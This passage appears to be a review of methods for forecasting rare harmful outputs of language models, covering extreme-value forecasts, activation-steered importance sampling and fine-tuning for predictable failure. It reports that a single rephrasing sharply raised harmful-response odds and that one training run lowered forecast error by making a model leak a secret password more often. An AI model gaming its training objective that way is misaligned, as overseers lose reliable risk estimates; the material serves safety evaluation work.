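Extreme value theory, the study of the largest values in random samples, predicts this straight line for a wide range of distributions. The line means that −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. For example, if the worst query in 100 has p = 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁴, the exponent's magnitude has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of 2/3. The forecast p for the worst query is then 10^(−2.7), or 0.2%, in 10,000 queries and 10^(−1.8), or 1.7%, in 100,000.

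Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. If the 72% and the 1.7 come from the same set of forecasts, the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

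Underestimates are the dangerous errors, and the straight-line method underestimated 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. But the test queries and the later queries came from the same distribution, and most of the experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence, even though a model can give the same dangerous answer in many other words.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the probability of any harmful response instead. A response with probability 10⁻⁴ will probably not appear in 500 ordinary samples, so they alter the model's internal activations to make it comply with harmful requests more often. They then sample from the altered model and weight each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The weighted share of harmful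 responses is an unbiased estimate for the original model. If the probability of a harmful response is 10⁻⁴ under the original model and one half under the altered one, 500 samples contain about 250 harmful responses, with an average weight of about 0.0002.

This method matched estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's weights and depends on an automated judge to decide which responses are harmful. A single test can miss many harmful responses. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it gave its single most likely answer, and to 74.0% of them at least once in 10,000 samples. One harmless-looking rephrasing raised a model's probability of a harmful response from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 0.0015.

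With these estimates, forecasting a worst case is simple if the threshold lies within the tested range. If a share q of test queries has a probability of harm above the threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds it is 1 − (1 − q)^n. For q = 0.1% and n = 1,000, this is 63%. Angell and colleagues checked the formula on 7,725 rephrasings, using 30% to predict the other 70%, and found good agreement. But they split the rephrasings at random, so versions of the same request could appear in both parts, and the new set was only about twice the size of the old one. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well the formula works for unfamiliar requests or a thousandfold increase in scale.

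The straight-line forecast did worse on a harder test. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied it to toxic messages that real users had sent to chatbots, and measured the probability that the response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

They separate the error into three parts. The first is random variation in the test set, which affects every model alike, apart from scale, and with ten points tends to make the forecast too high. The second depends on whether the tail of the scores is straight. If the highest scores rise faster than the line, the forecast is too low. The third arises when later queries include a rare kind that the test set lacks. In one of their experiments, 0.32% of the prompts were specially optimised attacks. A test set of 44 prompts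 contains none of these about 87% of the time, while a later set of 891 contains about three on average. When the test set contains none, the line describes only the ordinary prompts. No forecasting method can fix this if the scores on ordinary prompts carry no information about the rare ones.

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore fine-tune the model to make the forecast more accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large later set, and train the model to reduce the forecast's error on the later set. A model could lower this error by becoming more dangerous in a predictable way. In one run without safeguards, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest probability of leaking a secret password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Their main method blocks updates that would raise an input's risk score, but an update permitted for one input can still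 raise the score of another.

On new passwords, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for training that only lowered the risk. On the toxic messages, a version that changes the model as little as possible reduced the error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of messages. The method needs a large set of inputs that already includes the rare kinds, and Schwarzer and Niekum tested it only on the kinds of input used in training.
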